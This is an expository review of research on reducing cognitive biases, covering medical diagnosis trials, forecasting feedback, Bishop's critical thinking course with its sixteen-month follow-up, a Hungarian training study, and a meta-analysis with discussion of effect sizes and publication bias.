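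The Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry has argued since the early 2000s that doctors can learn to catch such errors. He described dozens of biases in medical terms. A doctor who has seen six patients with flu that morning may diagnose flu too readily in the seventh because of availability bias. A radiologist who finds one fracture may stop looking and miss another, an error called search satisfying. Confirmation bias makes a doctor interpret new test results as support for what the doctor already thinks.

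Croskerry's main remedy is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The doctor steps back from the first impression and asks what else the illness could be and which findings do not fit. In 2013 he and two colleagues set out a broader programme that included teaching doctors about biases and how to consider the opposite, using checklists and planned pauses, and reducing fatigue. They put education first because they thought most doctors did not yet realise how strongly biases affected them.

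The plan is reasonable, but Kenyon and Beaulac's objection about prompts applies, because a busy doctor has to remember the technique without being prompted.

### What the medical trials found

Several experiments had encouraging results. In 2010 Sílvia Mamede and colleagues studied hospital residents, doctors still training in a specialty. When the residents went back over a case and looked for findings that didn't fit their first diagnosis, they countered availability bias and diagnosed more accurately. Melissa Jenkins and Eric Youngstrom (2016) ran a randomised controlled trial on bipolar disorder in children, which clinicians easily confuse with other conditions. They taught clinicians about the relevant biases and how to consider alternatives, and the trained group did better at assessing patients and choosing treatment.

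Other attempts failed. Matthew Sibbald and colleagues (2019) gave people a general debiasing checklist to use while interpreting electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. It made no significant difference for beginners or experts, but the cases were fairly easy, so there was little room to improve. Taro Shimizu and colleagues (2013) tried the same checklist on medical students, also without success.

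*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) reviewed 87 studies, 60 of which reported at least partial success. Only 13 of the 87 dealt with health professionals. The rest were about the general public, and the most common target was people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own health. Partial success is also an easy standard, since a study that measured four outcomes could meet it by improving one.

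Tung and Melchiorre looked only at diagnosis and found 17 studies with 1,530 participants. In eight studies, at least one kind of training or tool made diagnoses more accurate. Five found no improvement, and the other four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Poor-quality research does not seem to explain the improvements, because five of the seven studies that Tung and Melchiorre rated as good found one, compared with one of the four they rated as poor.

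Lessons about biases did surprisingly well, with improvements in six of the eight studies that used them. Some of these studies do not really contradict Arkes's low opinion of such lessons alone, because they combined them with something else, such as a checklist. One of the six successful studies taught doctors about diseases that look alike rather than directly about bias.

The larger problem is that none of the 17 studies checked whether doctors diagnosed their own patients more accurately, and none had a long follow-up. Thirteen used written cases with a known answer. These test accuracy, so they are better than a quiz on biases, but they give the doctor all the relevant facts and often hint that something is hidden in them. A real patient may not mention the important symptom unless the doctor thinks to ask.

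### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Critics of Croskerry's approach, such as the Canadian medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman, think that doctors make most diagnostic mistakes because they do not know enough about the disease. Suppose a doctor sends home a young woman with chest pain and shortness of breath, believing that she had a panic attack, when she has a blood clot in her lung. Croskerry would say that he settled on the first diagnosis that fitted and stopped thinking. His critics would say that the doctor did not know well enough how a clot can present in someone her age, so a clot never seemed likely. Asking himself "what else could it be?" would not help if he could not think of a clot.

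The theories predict different results from training. If bias is the main cause, general advice about thinking should help with many diseases. If missing knowledge is the main cause, doctors should benefit from learning about particular diseases, and general advice should do little.

A randomised experiment that Mamede and colleagues published in 2020 is good evidence that knowledge matters. Teaching residents which features distinguish diseases that look alike protected the residents against availability bias. Tung and Melchiorre suggest that knowledge of diseases may matter more than lessons in reasoning for preventing such errors, though they add that residents may gain more from it than experienced doctors. Shimizu and colleagues' second checklist, which listed diseases to consider, did help students.

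The 2010 experiment supports the other side. The residents learned nothing new between their first and second diagnoses, so if they could correct a mistake by going back over the same case, they must already have known enough to avoid it. The bipolar disorder trial also taught clinicians how to reason about the diagnosis, but it covered only that condition, and they may have learned something about it during the training.

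Reviews of past mistakes are weaker evidence than either side's experiments. Reviewers know that the diagnosis was wrong, so hindsight bias can make the right one look obvious and the doctor look careless. They also cannot know what the doctor was thinking. If a record shows no test for a clot, the doctor could equally have forgotten about clots or considered one and dismissed the idea too quickly. That may be one reason the estimates range from 32% to 92%.

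Neither theory explains all the results, and the two are partly compatible. A recent case of flu most influences a doctor who cannot say exactly how flu differs from the current patient's illness. Teaching him the difference would then remove the bias without mentioning it. Going over a case again helps when the doctor has the knowledge but did not use it, which is probably more common among experienced doctors than among students. Shimizu and colleagues similarly suggested that their checklist failed because students have seen too few patients to have formed the mental shortcuts it was meant to correct.

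If they are right, researchers have mostly tested debiasing on the wrong people. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants in Tung and Melchiorre's review were fully qualified specialists.

There is a rough parallel in forecasting. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. Yet the political part of the Good Judgment training showed no benefit. Part of an hour is enough time to teach people to look up how often something has happened before, but too little to teach most of them much about politics.

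### Why quick, scored feedback may help

Forecasters in the tournament saw their Brier scores and rank, and Mellers and colleagues think this feedback helped them improve. The researchers compare it to the clear, repeated feedback that weather forecasters and bridge players get. An overconfident person can see that only seven of ten "certain" predictions came true, and can be less certain next time.

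Doctors rarely get such a record. If the young woman with the clot goes to another hospital, the doctor who sent her home will assume she recovered. Even when a patient gets better, the treatment may not be the reason. A doctor who has just learned to consider alternatives cannot easily find out whether doing so makes him more accurate or only slower, so he has little reason to continue. In the only study in the review that looked at the use of a checklist in a hospital, clinicians said they liked it but seldom used it.

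The trials do not prove that feedback caused the trained forecasters' advantage, because untrained forecasters saw their scores too. Untrained forecasters seem to have learned little from scores alone. In the second year, those with a year's experience had the same average Brier score as untrained newcomers (0.39), and in the third year the experienced group did slightly worse (0.36 compared with 0.33). The researchers had moved the best forecasters into elite teams, which made those who stayed less accurate on average, but probably not by enough to hide a large benefit from practice.

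Feedback may instead help people apply a method they already know. The gap between trained and untrained forecasters was wider among those with experience than among newcomers, at 13% compared with 10% in the second year and 9% compared with 3% in the third. This would be expected if scores helped people use their training. But experienced forecasters had chosen to come back, and in the third year the gap was wider because the untrained ones did worse, not because the trained ones did better.

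The feedback was not especially quick either, since the average question stayed open for more than three months. People can practise calibration much faster with general-knowledge questions, by saying how sure they are and then checking the answer. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* reports that the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, had developers build a calibration game like this for its staff. Players might still be overconfident about grants after becoming well calibrated on trivia.

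To test whether feedback makes doctors more accurate, a hospital could teach all its doctors to consider alternatives and have them write down a probability for each diagnosis. A few weeks later, it could send a randomly chosen half of them a note saying what each patient turned out to have, and then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

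## A semester of critical thinking and its effect after sixteen months

Students on a university course can practise for months on problems with known answers while a teacher corrects their mistakes, whereas the forecasters trained for less than an hour and doctors seldom find out whether they were right. Critical thinking courses are common in American colleges, but researchers had little evidence that they reduce bias. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical thinking classes can reduce common biases*, compared 113 students on such a course with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes, and tested some of them again sixteen months after the course ended.

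Michael Bishop, a philosopher at Florida State University, taught the course himself. In *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (2026), he traces the course to a book he wrote with J. D. Trout, in which they argued that good reasoning strategies are reliable, easy to use and useful. He stopped teaching rules of logic and probability because they took too much effort, and informal fallacies because he doubted they were much use. Instead he taught simple rules, each with a rhyme.

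### Five rules and an easy case for each

The study tested five of these rules. Each forbids drawing a conclusion from a certain kind of evidence, so it is fairly easy to tell when someone has broken it.

| Subject | What the rule forbids | Easy case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causation | Inferring a cause from a correlation alone | Someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate |
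| Regression to the mean | Finding a special cause for a return to normal after an extreme result | Very tall teenagers tend to have shorter best friends |
| Sunk costs | Treating money, time or effort that is gone for good as a reason for a choice | A young person stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put into it |
| Opportunity costs | Accepting or rejecting an option without considering the alternatives | Someone who may keep one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without opening the others |
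| Gambler's fallacy | Expecting chance events to make up for an earlier run | A fair coin comes up heads several times in a row |

The rhyme for the last rule is "You should guess runs regress but doubt they even out." Suppose a fair coin comes up heads in 15 of its first 20 tosses. The best guess for the next 80 tosses is 40 heads and 40 tails, which would make 55 heads in 100. The share of heads would fall from 75% to 55%, but there would still be 10 more heads than tails, as there were after the first 20 tosses.

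Bishop's teaching has two steps. In the first, which he and his colleagues call commitment, he presents an easy case and asks students what is wrong with the reasoning. Most see the mistake and soon persuade the rest. With a little prompting, the students usually state the rule themselves, and he invites them to commit to it. Bishop and colleagues write that none of the thousands of students they have taught has ever publicly refused.

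The second step, recognition, takes the rest of the semester. Students work through many harder problems, with different rules mixed together so that they have to identify which one applies. For example, they might consider whether capital punishment deters murder and whether an exercise programme works. Answering either question requires a comparison with people or places that didn't have the punishment or the programme. A student who misses this may answer the first question from political views and the second from personal experience. When students break a rule they have accepted, the teacher reminds them of the easy case, perhaps by asking whether the problem is like the one with the envelopes.

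The Michigan researchers found in the 1980s that people may know a rule but not see where it applies, and this step addresses that problem. Bishop and colleagues suspect that public commitment also helps, because students who have confidently defended a rule are embarrassed to break it. However, the students also had grades to earn, rhymes to remember and a lot of feedback, and the study cannot show which of these mattered.

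### Sam's beach house

In one test question, a man called Sam takes a week's holiday every year. Three months ago he paid a $500 deposit on a beach house. He now realises that he would enjoy a mountain resort far more, but he cannot get the deposit back. Students had to accept those facts and rate how much reason they gave for concluding that the deposit is a factor in favour of going to the beach, from 1 (no reason) through 4 (moderate reason) to 7 (very strong reason).

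According to the sunk-cost rule, the right rating for the conclusion is 1, because the $500 is gone wherever Sam spends his week. At the start of the semester, students on the critical thinking course rated the conclusion 5.37 on average, and the other students rated it 5.53. By the end, the trained students' average was 1.41 and the others' was 5.55.

The question has a flaw, which both a referee for the journal and a reader of Bishop's article noticed. A deposit normally counts towards the bill. If each holiday costs $1,500, Sam still owes $1,000 for the beach house but would pay the full $1,500 for the mountains, and saving $500 is a good reason to prefer the beach. Bishop replied that the lower future cost does matter and that considering it does not break the rule. He is right about the rule, but his reply makes the test question look worse, because a student who thought about the remaining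 bill could reasonably answer 4 or 5 and would get the same score as one who just hated to waste the deposit.

The question about opportunity costs has a similar weakness. In it, a contract will cost a company $50,000 more than it brings in, and the conclusion is that the company should not sign. Bishop and colleagues count this as a weak argument because every alternative might be worse. But most people would assume that the company can refuse the contract and lose nothing, which makes the loss an excellent reason to refuse. The trained students may have partly learned how their teacher reads such questions.

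### Results at the end of the course

The table gives the average ratings of all 397 students. Lower ratings are better, except in the last two rows, where the arguments were sound.

| Question | Trained, start | Trained, end | Others, start | Others, end | Effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
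| Sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Sound causal argument | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Sound practical argument | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The effects on the first four rules are very large. Bishop and colleagues list earlier experiments on the same biases, and none had an effect above 0.75. In three experiments, 15 minutes of mindfulness meditation reduced the sunk-cost bias by 0.49 to 0.75, and a lesson on causal diagrams improved students' judgement of correlations by only 0.33 after a week. These interventions were far shorter than a semester, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method works best per hour.

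The course made no detectable difference to the gambler's fallacy, the only rule that deals directly with games of chance, probably because both groups had mostly rejected the fallacy from the start. In his commentary on the study (2026), the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes imagined how many lives would be better if people could resist those who encourage them to speculate and gamble.

The teacher trainer Andrew Watson was more suspicious. In Learning & the Brain's *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, he quotes a friend's warning that effects above 1 in education research are almost always suspect. A close match between the lesson and the test can produce such effects without any error in the data. For example, a class that learns the capital of Kazakhstan will do far better than other classes when asked to name it. Bishop's students had the harder task of recognising a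 rule in a story that did not mention it, but the test covered exactly the rules they had spent months practising.

Watson cites the version the journal published in April 2026, and the effects he gives, from 0.91 to 2.01, match those in the manuscript accepted that January. The manuscript contains one error, a test statistic for the gambler's fallacy (*F* = 6.60) that does not fit the *p* value beside it (.07). That *p* value would require an *F* of about 3.30, but the effect is small with either figure.

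### Whether students had just become more critical

A student could do well on the five rules by distrusting every argument, so the researchers added two arguments that break none of them. One varies the causation question, in which a country passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over two years, and someone concludes that the law worked. The sound version adds that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. The other sound argument repeats the $50,000 contract, except that the company could sign a profitable contract with someone else.

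At the end of the course, the trained students rated the crime argument 2.73 without the comparison and 3.97 with it. The other students rated it higher without the comparison, at 4.65, than with it, at 4.24. Perhaps they only considered that crime might have been falling anyway when they read about the other countries. The trained students rated the contract argument 2.24 when it mentioned no alternative and 5.88 when it did. General distrust would have lowered all of their ratings, so they had learned to tell better arguments from worse ones.

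### Sixteen months later

The researchers then emailed everyone new questions and offered a $10 gift certificate for answering them. Only 94 students answered, 28 from the critical thinking course and 66 from the other classes, about a quarter of each group.

The new sunk-cost question was about a war. Freedonia has fought its neighbour for four years over an island and has lost many lives and much money. It will win if it fights on, but it could instead sign a peace treaty and give up the island. The conclusion is that its past losses are a reason to continue. In the regression question, a coach gives swimmers an award after a great race, sees them swim more slowly in the next one and blames the award. The flight instructors who thought praise made trainees land worse made the same mistake.

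Bishop and colleagues report effects between 0.83 and 1.06 on the four rules at this stage, and their abstract describes effects above 0.80 that lasted at least sixteen months. But these numbers don't measure the difference between the groups at sixteen months. They match, give or take rounding, the formula

*d* = 2√(*F* ÷ *df*)

In this formula, *F* measures how differently the two groups' ratings changed over all three tests, compared with the variation among students, and *df* depends on the number of students. For regression to the mean, *F* is 20.99 and *df* is 91, which gives 0.96. Even if the trained students had forgotten everything by the third test, *F* could still be large because the groups had differed so much on the second.

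The last two columns below show the difference at each test as *d*, calculated with the usual formula from the paper's averages and standard deviations for the 94 students who took all three tests. A positive number means that the trained students rated the argument lower.

| Question | Effect as reported | Gap at the end of the course | Gap after 16 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causation | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
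| Regression to the mean | 0.96 | 1.85 | 0.64 |
| Sunk costs | 1.00 | 2.44 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity costs | 1.06 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Sound causal argument | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Sound practical argument | 0.41 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

The reported figures therefore understate three of the lasting gaps and overstate the one for regression. All four gaps are too large to be chance, but with 28 trained students they are imprecise. The true gap for regression could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The gap for sunk costs also needs correcting because, among the students who came back, those on the critical thinking course had rated the beach house argument 0.43 standard deviations lower before the course began. Subtracting this leaves about 0.9.

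Some of the gaps shrank a great deal, which may reflect changes in the questions as well as forgetting. The untrained students' average on sunk costs fell from 5.38 to 4.17, so the war argument was probably less tempting than the one about the beach house. The new causation question may have been harder. Its argument was that pollution rules had no effect because pollution was unchanged a year later, and even trained students gave this an average of 3.39, not far below "moderate reason".

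After sixteen months, trained students also rated the two sound arguments lower than the other students did, by 0.5 and 0.7 points. Bishop and colleagues are unsure whether the course had made students too suspicious or suitably humble. A general reluctance to accept arguments could explain about half of the 1.1-point gap in ratings of the regression argument, but much less of the gaps on sunk costs (2.3 points) and opportunity costs (2.6 points).

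Although the response rate was low, the 28 who responded were not simply the best students, since they had finished the course with scores much like those of all 113. But scores at the end of the course don't show who went on using the rules, and students who had forgotten the subject may have been less inclined to answer an email about it.

The team had also run a similar study a year earlier, with 147 students on the critical thinking course and 248 in other classes. Trained students again did better on every rule but the gambler's fallacy, both at the end of the semester and about four months later. That study had no check for general scepticism, and only 39% and 33% of students answered its two delayed tests. Still, the similar result in a second group of students makes it unlikely that the main result was a fluke.

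### One teacher, chosen courses and a familiar test

Students chose their own courses, so those who chose critical thinking may have been keener to improve their reasoning. The two groups gave almost the same ratings at the start, and the untrained students did not improve during the semester, so simply growing older cannot explain the trained students' gains. The course may still have worked better on students who wanted it than it would on a random class.

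The researchers did not register their analysis in advance either, which would be a serious concern if the results were barely significant. But no reasonable choice of analysis would eliminate a fall from 5.37 to 1.41, and the researchers have put their data and materials online.

A bigger limitation is that all the trained students came from just two classes with the same teacher, who had spent years developing the course, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on him. The other classes did not teach the five rules. When a reader asked whether the new course worked better than a traditional one covering logic and fallacies, Bishop answered that the study gave no evidence on that question.

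Each bias also had only one question per test. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, Białek and Biesiada (2025) gave 395 people short stories about sunk costs, several from Arkes and Blumer's original work. People who fell for one story were only slightly more likely to fall for another. The sets of stories scored between 0.14 and 0.57 on a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. Białek and Biesiada suspect that different stories involve different motives, such as dislike of waste or the wish to look dependable.

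If so, a student's answers about a holiday and a war are poor evidence of a general tendency to honour sunk costs. But inconsistent questions cannot easily explain why the trained group did so much better on both. Students who reject the same bad reason in two such different stories have probably learned something that applies to more than one kind of story. It is unclear how widely it applies, and more questions would have helped to show this.

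The test conditions may also have helped the students. Every question had the same layout, with a statement of facts, a conclusion and a scale, and the students knew that the survey came from their old teacher's team. A former student who saw that layout would have good reason to look for a mistake. Bishop himself wonders whether the students rated sound arguments lower because they were wary of anything a critical thinking teacher might propose. The study therefore cannot answer Kahneman's objection that the world provides no cues, whereas the Michigan telephone survey about sport was at least an attempt to answer it.

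One of Bishop's readers argued that the students had learned critical thinking as a subject, not the ability to think critically about other subjects. Bishop replied that the questions came from everyday life and that the opportunity-cost rule applies to almost any decision worth thinking about. The rule is that general, but the study tested only whether students applied it to arguments on a survey. Florida State University (2026) went further, announcing that the course prompts students to avoid these biases in their personal and professional lives, but nobody observed what the students bought, which jobs they left or how long they stayed in failing relationships.

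### Ten biases in three hours

A shorter course was much less successful in a Hungarian study. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, randomly assigned 154 university students to one of two training groups or to a group without training. The three-hour training covered ten biases, including sunk costs, regression to the mean, anchoring and overconfidence.

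The researchers wanted to know whether analogies help people recognise a bias in a new setting. In the analogy training, students worked in twos and threes to find what several stories about the same bias had in common. They then recalled or imagined showing the bias themselves, and planned how to avoid it. In the simpler awareness training, they watched a presentation with an explanation, examples and advice. One group learned six of the biases by analogy and the other four from the presentation, and the second group did the reverse.

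Students took an online test the day before the training and a similar one four weeks afterwards, with one multiple-choice question for each of nine biases. The researchers had no comparable question for the planning fallacy. Analogy training improved the combined score on four statistical questions, which covered sample size, base rates, regression and whether two things vary together. Of these, only the question about sample size showed a significant gain on its own. The students did not improve significantly on sunk costs, anchoring, framing, overconfidence or outcome bias, which is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

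Random assignment makes this study stronger than Bishop's in one important way, but it could easily have missed a useful improvement. Before the training, 42% of students answered the sunk-cost question correctly. If the training had raised this to 62% in one group of 50, a simple comparison with the untrained group would have had about an even chance of detecting the difference. A question with one right answer is also less sensitive than a seven-point scale, which can show when a student has merely become doubtful.

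Practice is another likely reason for the difference. Aczel and colleagues spent three hours on ten biases, an average of 18 minutes each, and covered each one in a single session. Bishop's students returned to the same few rules for months and had to pick the right one each time. His course did especially well on sunk costs, where the Hungarian training had no detectable effect, so it seems that teaching can reduce this bias. The Hungarian students also had only 30 to 60 seconds for each question on their second test.

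Four weeks after the training, Aczel and colleagues also asked the students whether they had used what they learned to make any everyday decision differently. Of those who had trained, 46% said yes.

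## What the trials show when pooled

The Hungarian students had hardly improved four weeks after their three hours of training, while Bishop's students improved by as much as two standard deviations over a semester. When studies disagree this much, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects of all studies that meet certain criteria. Swaryandini and colleagues did this for randomised trials that taught students to resist cognitive biases, and published the result in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

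The project began with a list of 50 cognitive biases that Elon Musk posted online, saying that people should learn about them when young. A team at the University of Queensland wanted to know whether that would help. Early on, the team asked readers of LessWrong to add trials to a starting list of ten, and said it hoped the review would directly help groups such as CFAR. Yudkowsky had complained on the same website in 2009 that it was hard to tell good rationality training from bad.

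### An average effect of 0.26

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a commentary by two of the researchers, says that the team spent three years on the review, screened 19,636 abstracts and read over 1,000 papers in full. The review included 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants and 383 effect sizes. The researchers pooled 160 effects from 41 of the trials to test whether training made students less likely to commit biases. The average effect was *g* = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.14 to 0.39.

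An effect of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of untrained students. The ends of the interval correspond to the 56th and 65th percentiles. If someone picked one trained and one untrained student at random, the trained one would do better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the training did nothing.

Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects Cohen would call small are large compared with what most programmes achieve in the field. By that standard, 0.26 looks respectable for a short course. But raising reading scores by 0.26 on a national test is a greater achievement than raising them by 0.26 on questions the teachers wrote themselves, and most bias tests are more like the teachers'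 questions.

### How pooling works

A meta-analysis does not simply add up the effects and divide by their number, because a trial with 400 students is more informative than one with 40. It uses a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + variance between trials)

The sampling variance measures how much a trial's result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial with other students. For two equal groups, it is roughly 4 divided by the total number of students. The variance between trials measures how much the true effects differ, for instance because some courses are better than others.

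Suppose a trial with 40 students finds an effect of 0.8 and a trial with 400 finds 0.2. Their sampling variances are about 0.10 and 0.01. If both courses had the same true effect, the large trial would get ten times the weight of the small one, and the pooled effect would be 0.25. But if true effects vary between courses with a variance of 0.05, adding this to each sampling variance gives 0.15 and 0.06. The large trial then gets only 2.5 times the weight, and the pooled effect is 0.37. The weights are closer because even a perfectly precise trial would measure the effect of only one course.

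Most trials also contribute several effects, in this case about four each. The effects within a trial come from the same students, so the analysis must not count a trial with ten tests as ten trials.

A headteacher choosing a course needs to know more than the average effect. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, distinguish the confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, from the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall. If courses differ a lot in their effects, the prediction interval can be very wide even when the confidence interval is narrow.

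The width of the confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much the courses' effects differed. The trials averaged about 200 students. If all the courses had worked equally well, 41 trials of that size would have produced an interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.30, but the real interval is almost three times as wide. A standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.4 in the true effects would explain this. If those effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the courses had no benefit or made students more biased. This rough estimate suggests that the choice of course matters at least as much as the decision to teach the subject.

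### Practice, feedback and the number of biases

According to the commentary, educational games worked better than lectures, and courses on several biases better than courses on one. Training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence. Swaryandini gives a reason for this in *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025): most people go on thinking they are above-average drivers because nobody tells them otherwise.

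Michael Noetel, a psychologist on the team, told the education news site EducationHQ that the traditional university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario", because students rarely make a judgement and find out whether it was right. Video game players do so constantly. Noetel thinks this practice matters more than the game itself. A teacher without a game could have students make predictions about the world or their own lives and later check how accurate they were.

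This advice fits what Bishop did in his classroom, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Researchers randomly assigned students to training or a comparison group within each trial, but they didn't choose at random which trials used a game and which used a lecture. A team with the money to build a game may also have run longer sessions or used tests that matched the training more closely, and either could explain a larger effect. Likewise, a course on six biases may work better than a course on one because it lasts longer.

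Trials that compared the methods directly are more convincing, and they do not all favour games. Korteling and colleagues describe eight studies in which games generally did better than videos. But in the trial where a slideshow lecture lost much of its effect after four weeks, a game worked no better and its effect also faded. Only students who received both the lecture and the game kept their improvement. In another experiment, two games beat a video on the same biases immediately after training, but twelve weeks later neither game did.

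John Sweller, an educational psychologist, has argued that no teaching method has been shown to produce critical thinking in general. He told EducationHQ that people who can think critically about something can do so because they know a lot about it. Geoffrey Norman, the critic of Croskerry's approach to medical training, writes in *The stories the data can tell* (2026) that despite years of research there is little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces them.

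Norman was writing about medical education, but if his statement applies to students in general, the pooled result contradicts it. The result conflicts less with Sweller's view, because a student who learns the rule about sunk costs has gained a piece of knowledge and may use it on test questions about sunk costs without thinking better about anything else.

### Which bias is hardest to change

The researchers name different biases as the hardest to change. The abstract of the meta-analysis says that some biases, such as the representativeness heuristic, seemed difficult to overcome. The commentary says that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge" and does not mention representativeness. Both statements can be true, since the abstract gives representativeness only as an example, but neither comes with a figure showing which bias changed less.

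Other trials only partly support either statement. In three of the studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, a training video did not reduce confirmation bias, although games on the same subject did. Playing a second time also helped more against confirmation bias than against the fundamental attribution error. These results suggest that people seldom overcome confirmation bias just by hearing about it, but can learn to do better on tests of it with enough practice.

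Those tests mostly measure how people check a hypothesis, which is why Korteling and colleagues doubted that the Paris result showed a general change. A supporter of the death penalty could solve every card puzzle and still dismiss studies he dislikes. If some trials in the meta-analysis measured this broader habit of dismissing unwelcome evidence, their results could be much worse than those of the games.

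Representativeness also covers several errors. The trial of the slideshow and the game tested four: relying on stereotypes, ignoring base rates, ignoring sample size, and the gambler's fallacy. The training reduced the first three but not the fourth. In *Debiasing Decisions*, representativeness had the largest reductions of the six biases. Whether training appears to reduce representativeness or confirmation bias overall may therefore depend on which errors a researcher tested.

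### Why every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias

Swaryandini and colleagues rated all the trials they reviewed as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means weaknesses in a study that could push its result away from the truth, not cognitive biases. Reviewers typically check how researchers assigned people to groups, how many people dropped out, who scored the tests, and whether the paper reports everything the researchers measured.

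A sound trial can receive an unclear rating if it is poorly reported. If a paper says only that the researchers assigned students at random, readers cannot tell whether a teacher was able to move a keen student into the trained group. A high rating is more worrying. Suppose a fifth of the trained students found the course dull and skipped the final test, while nearly everyone in the comparison group took it. The trained group would look better because its least interested members did not take the test.

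Students in training trials also know whether they have had the training, and those who have may try harder on the test or work out what the researchers want to see. Drug researchers can give the comparison group a dummy pill, but a dummy course on biases is harder to make convincing.

Other research on psychological training has had a lower risk of bias. *From happiness to meaning*, a review of positive psychology, rated 37% of the randomised trials as low risk, 45% as raising some concerns and 18% as high risk. The two reviews may have differed in strictness, but these ratings show that trials of this general kind can be rated low risk.

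Swaryandini and colleagues had no trials at low risk of bias, so they could not check whether the best studies agreed with the rest. Reviewers often make this comparison, and they stop trusting the average if the effect disappears in the best studies. Pooling reduces random error, because chance errors in different trials tend to cancel out, but if most of the trials are biased in the same direction, the average will be too.

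### How unpublished trials could inflate the average

The meta-analysis also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful results than failures. The bias matters most when trials are small. *How big a sample do I need?* shows why with imaginary samples from a population in which the true effect is 0.3. The results from samples of 10 or 20 vary so widely that many look as if the treatment did nothing.

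Suppose that 100 teams each test a course whose true effect is 0.1, with 50 trained and 50 untrained students. By chance, about seven teams will find an effect above 0.39, the threshold for statistical significance. Those seven results will average 0.48, and the other 93 will average 0.07. If journals publish all seven significant results but only nine of the others, the published average will be 0.25, almost the same as the average Swaryandini and colleagues found.

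That example assumes extreme selection. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic estimate. They analysed 605 meta-analyses in psychology, among many from other fields, and estimated that selective publication had inflated the average effect in psychology by a factor of 1.39, or by 0.13 in absolute terms. Li and colleagues describe a comparison that found a larger gap. It covered 15 topics on which psychologists had both a meta-analysis and a large replication, in which many laboratories repeat one experiment under a shared plan and publish the result whatever it is. On average, the estimates from the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those from the replications.

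The table shows what would be left of 0.26 if each of these figures applied to it.

| Assumed inflation | Remaining effect | Percentile of untrained students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.26 | 60th |
| Factor of 1.39 | 0.19 | 57th |
| 0.13 in absolute terms | 0.13 | 55th |
| Factor of 3 | 0.09 | 54th |

None of these figures comes from research on debiasing, and inflation differs between fields. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) re-examines 74 meta-analyses from a leading journal of applied psychology and finds no substantial publication bias on average. Differences in procedure may also explain some of the threefold gap, because a meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment, while a replication usually covers only one. The true average effect of bias training is probably positive but below 0.26, and only a large trial with a published plan could show by how much.

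### Why single studies report much larger effects

Effects reached 1.8 in *Debiasing Decisions* and 2.0 at the end of Bishop's course. These are about seven or eight times the pooled average, for several reasons.

One is the similarity between the lesson and the test. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) notes that education programmes often have effects twice as large on the researchers' own tests as on independent ones. Researchers tend to ask about exactly what they taught, sometimes in the same words. A few questions can then produce much of the effect. In one trial the paper cites, leaving out a single question reduced the effect by 40%. Bishop's results are especially open to this problem because he used only one question per bias.

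The length of the training also matters. Bishop's students practised a few rules for months, far longer than a typical debiasing lesson. But length cannot explain the results in *Debiasing Decisions*, where the training was short.

The lack of an untrained group and the formula for *d*, which used the spread of people's changes, better explain the results of those experiments. Bishop had a comparison group, but students chose their own courses. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin analysed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found significantly larger effects in those without random assignment, according to a summary in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021).

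Cheung and Slavin also found that effects were about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished reports, and about twice as large in small studies as in large ones. In HuffPost's *Experiments*, Slavin gives the average effect as 0.38 for samples of up to 100 and 0.11 for samples of at least 3,000. A larger repetition of a small study with a spectacular result would therefore probably show a smaller effect. But these factors overlap, since small studies often use the researchers' own tests, so multiplying them all together would be wrong.

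A course can also be better than average. If the true effects of courses have a standard deviation of nearly 0.4, about one in twenty courses will have a true effect above 0.9. But the largest reported effects will usually be partly due to luck, so later results for those courses will tend to be closer to the average.

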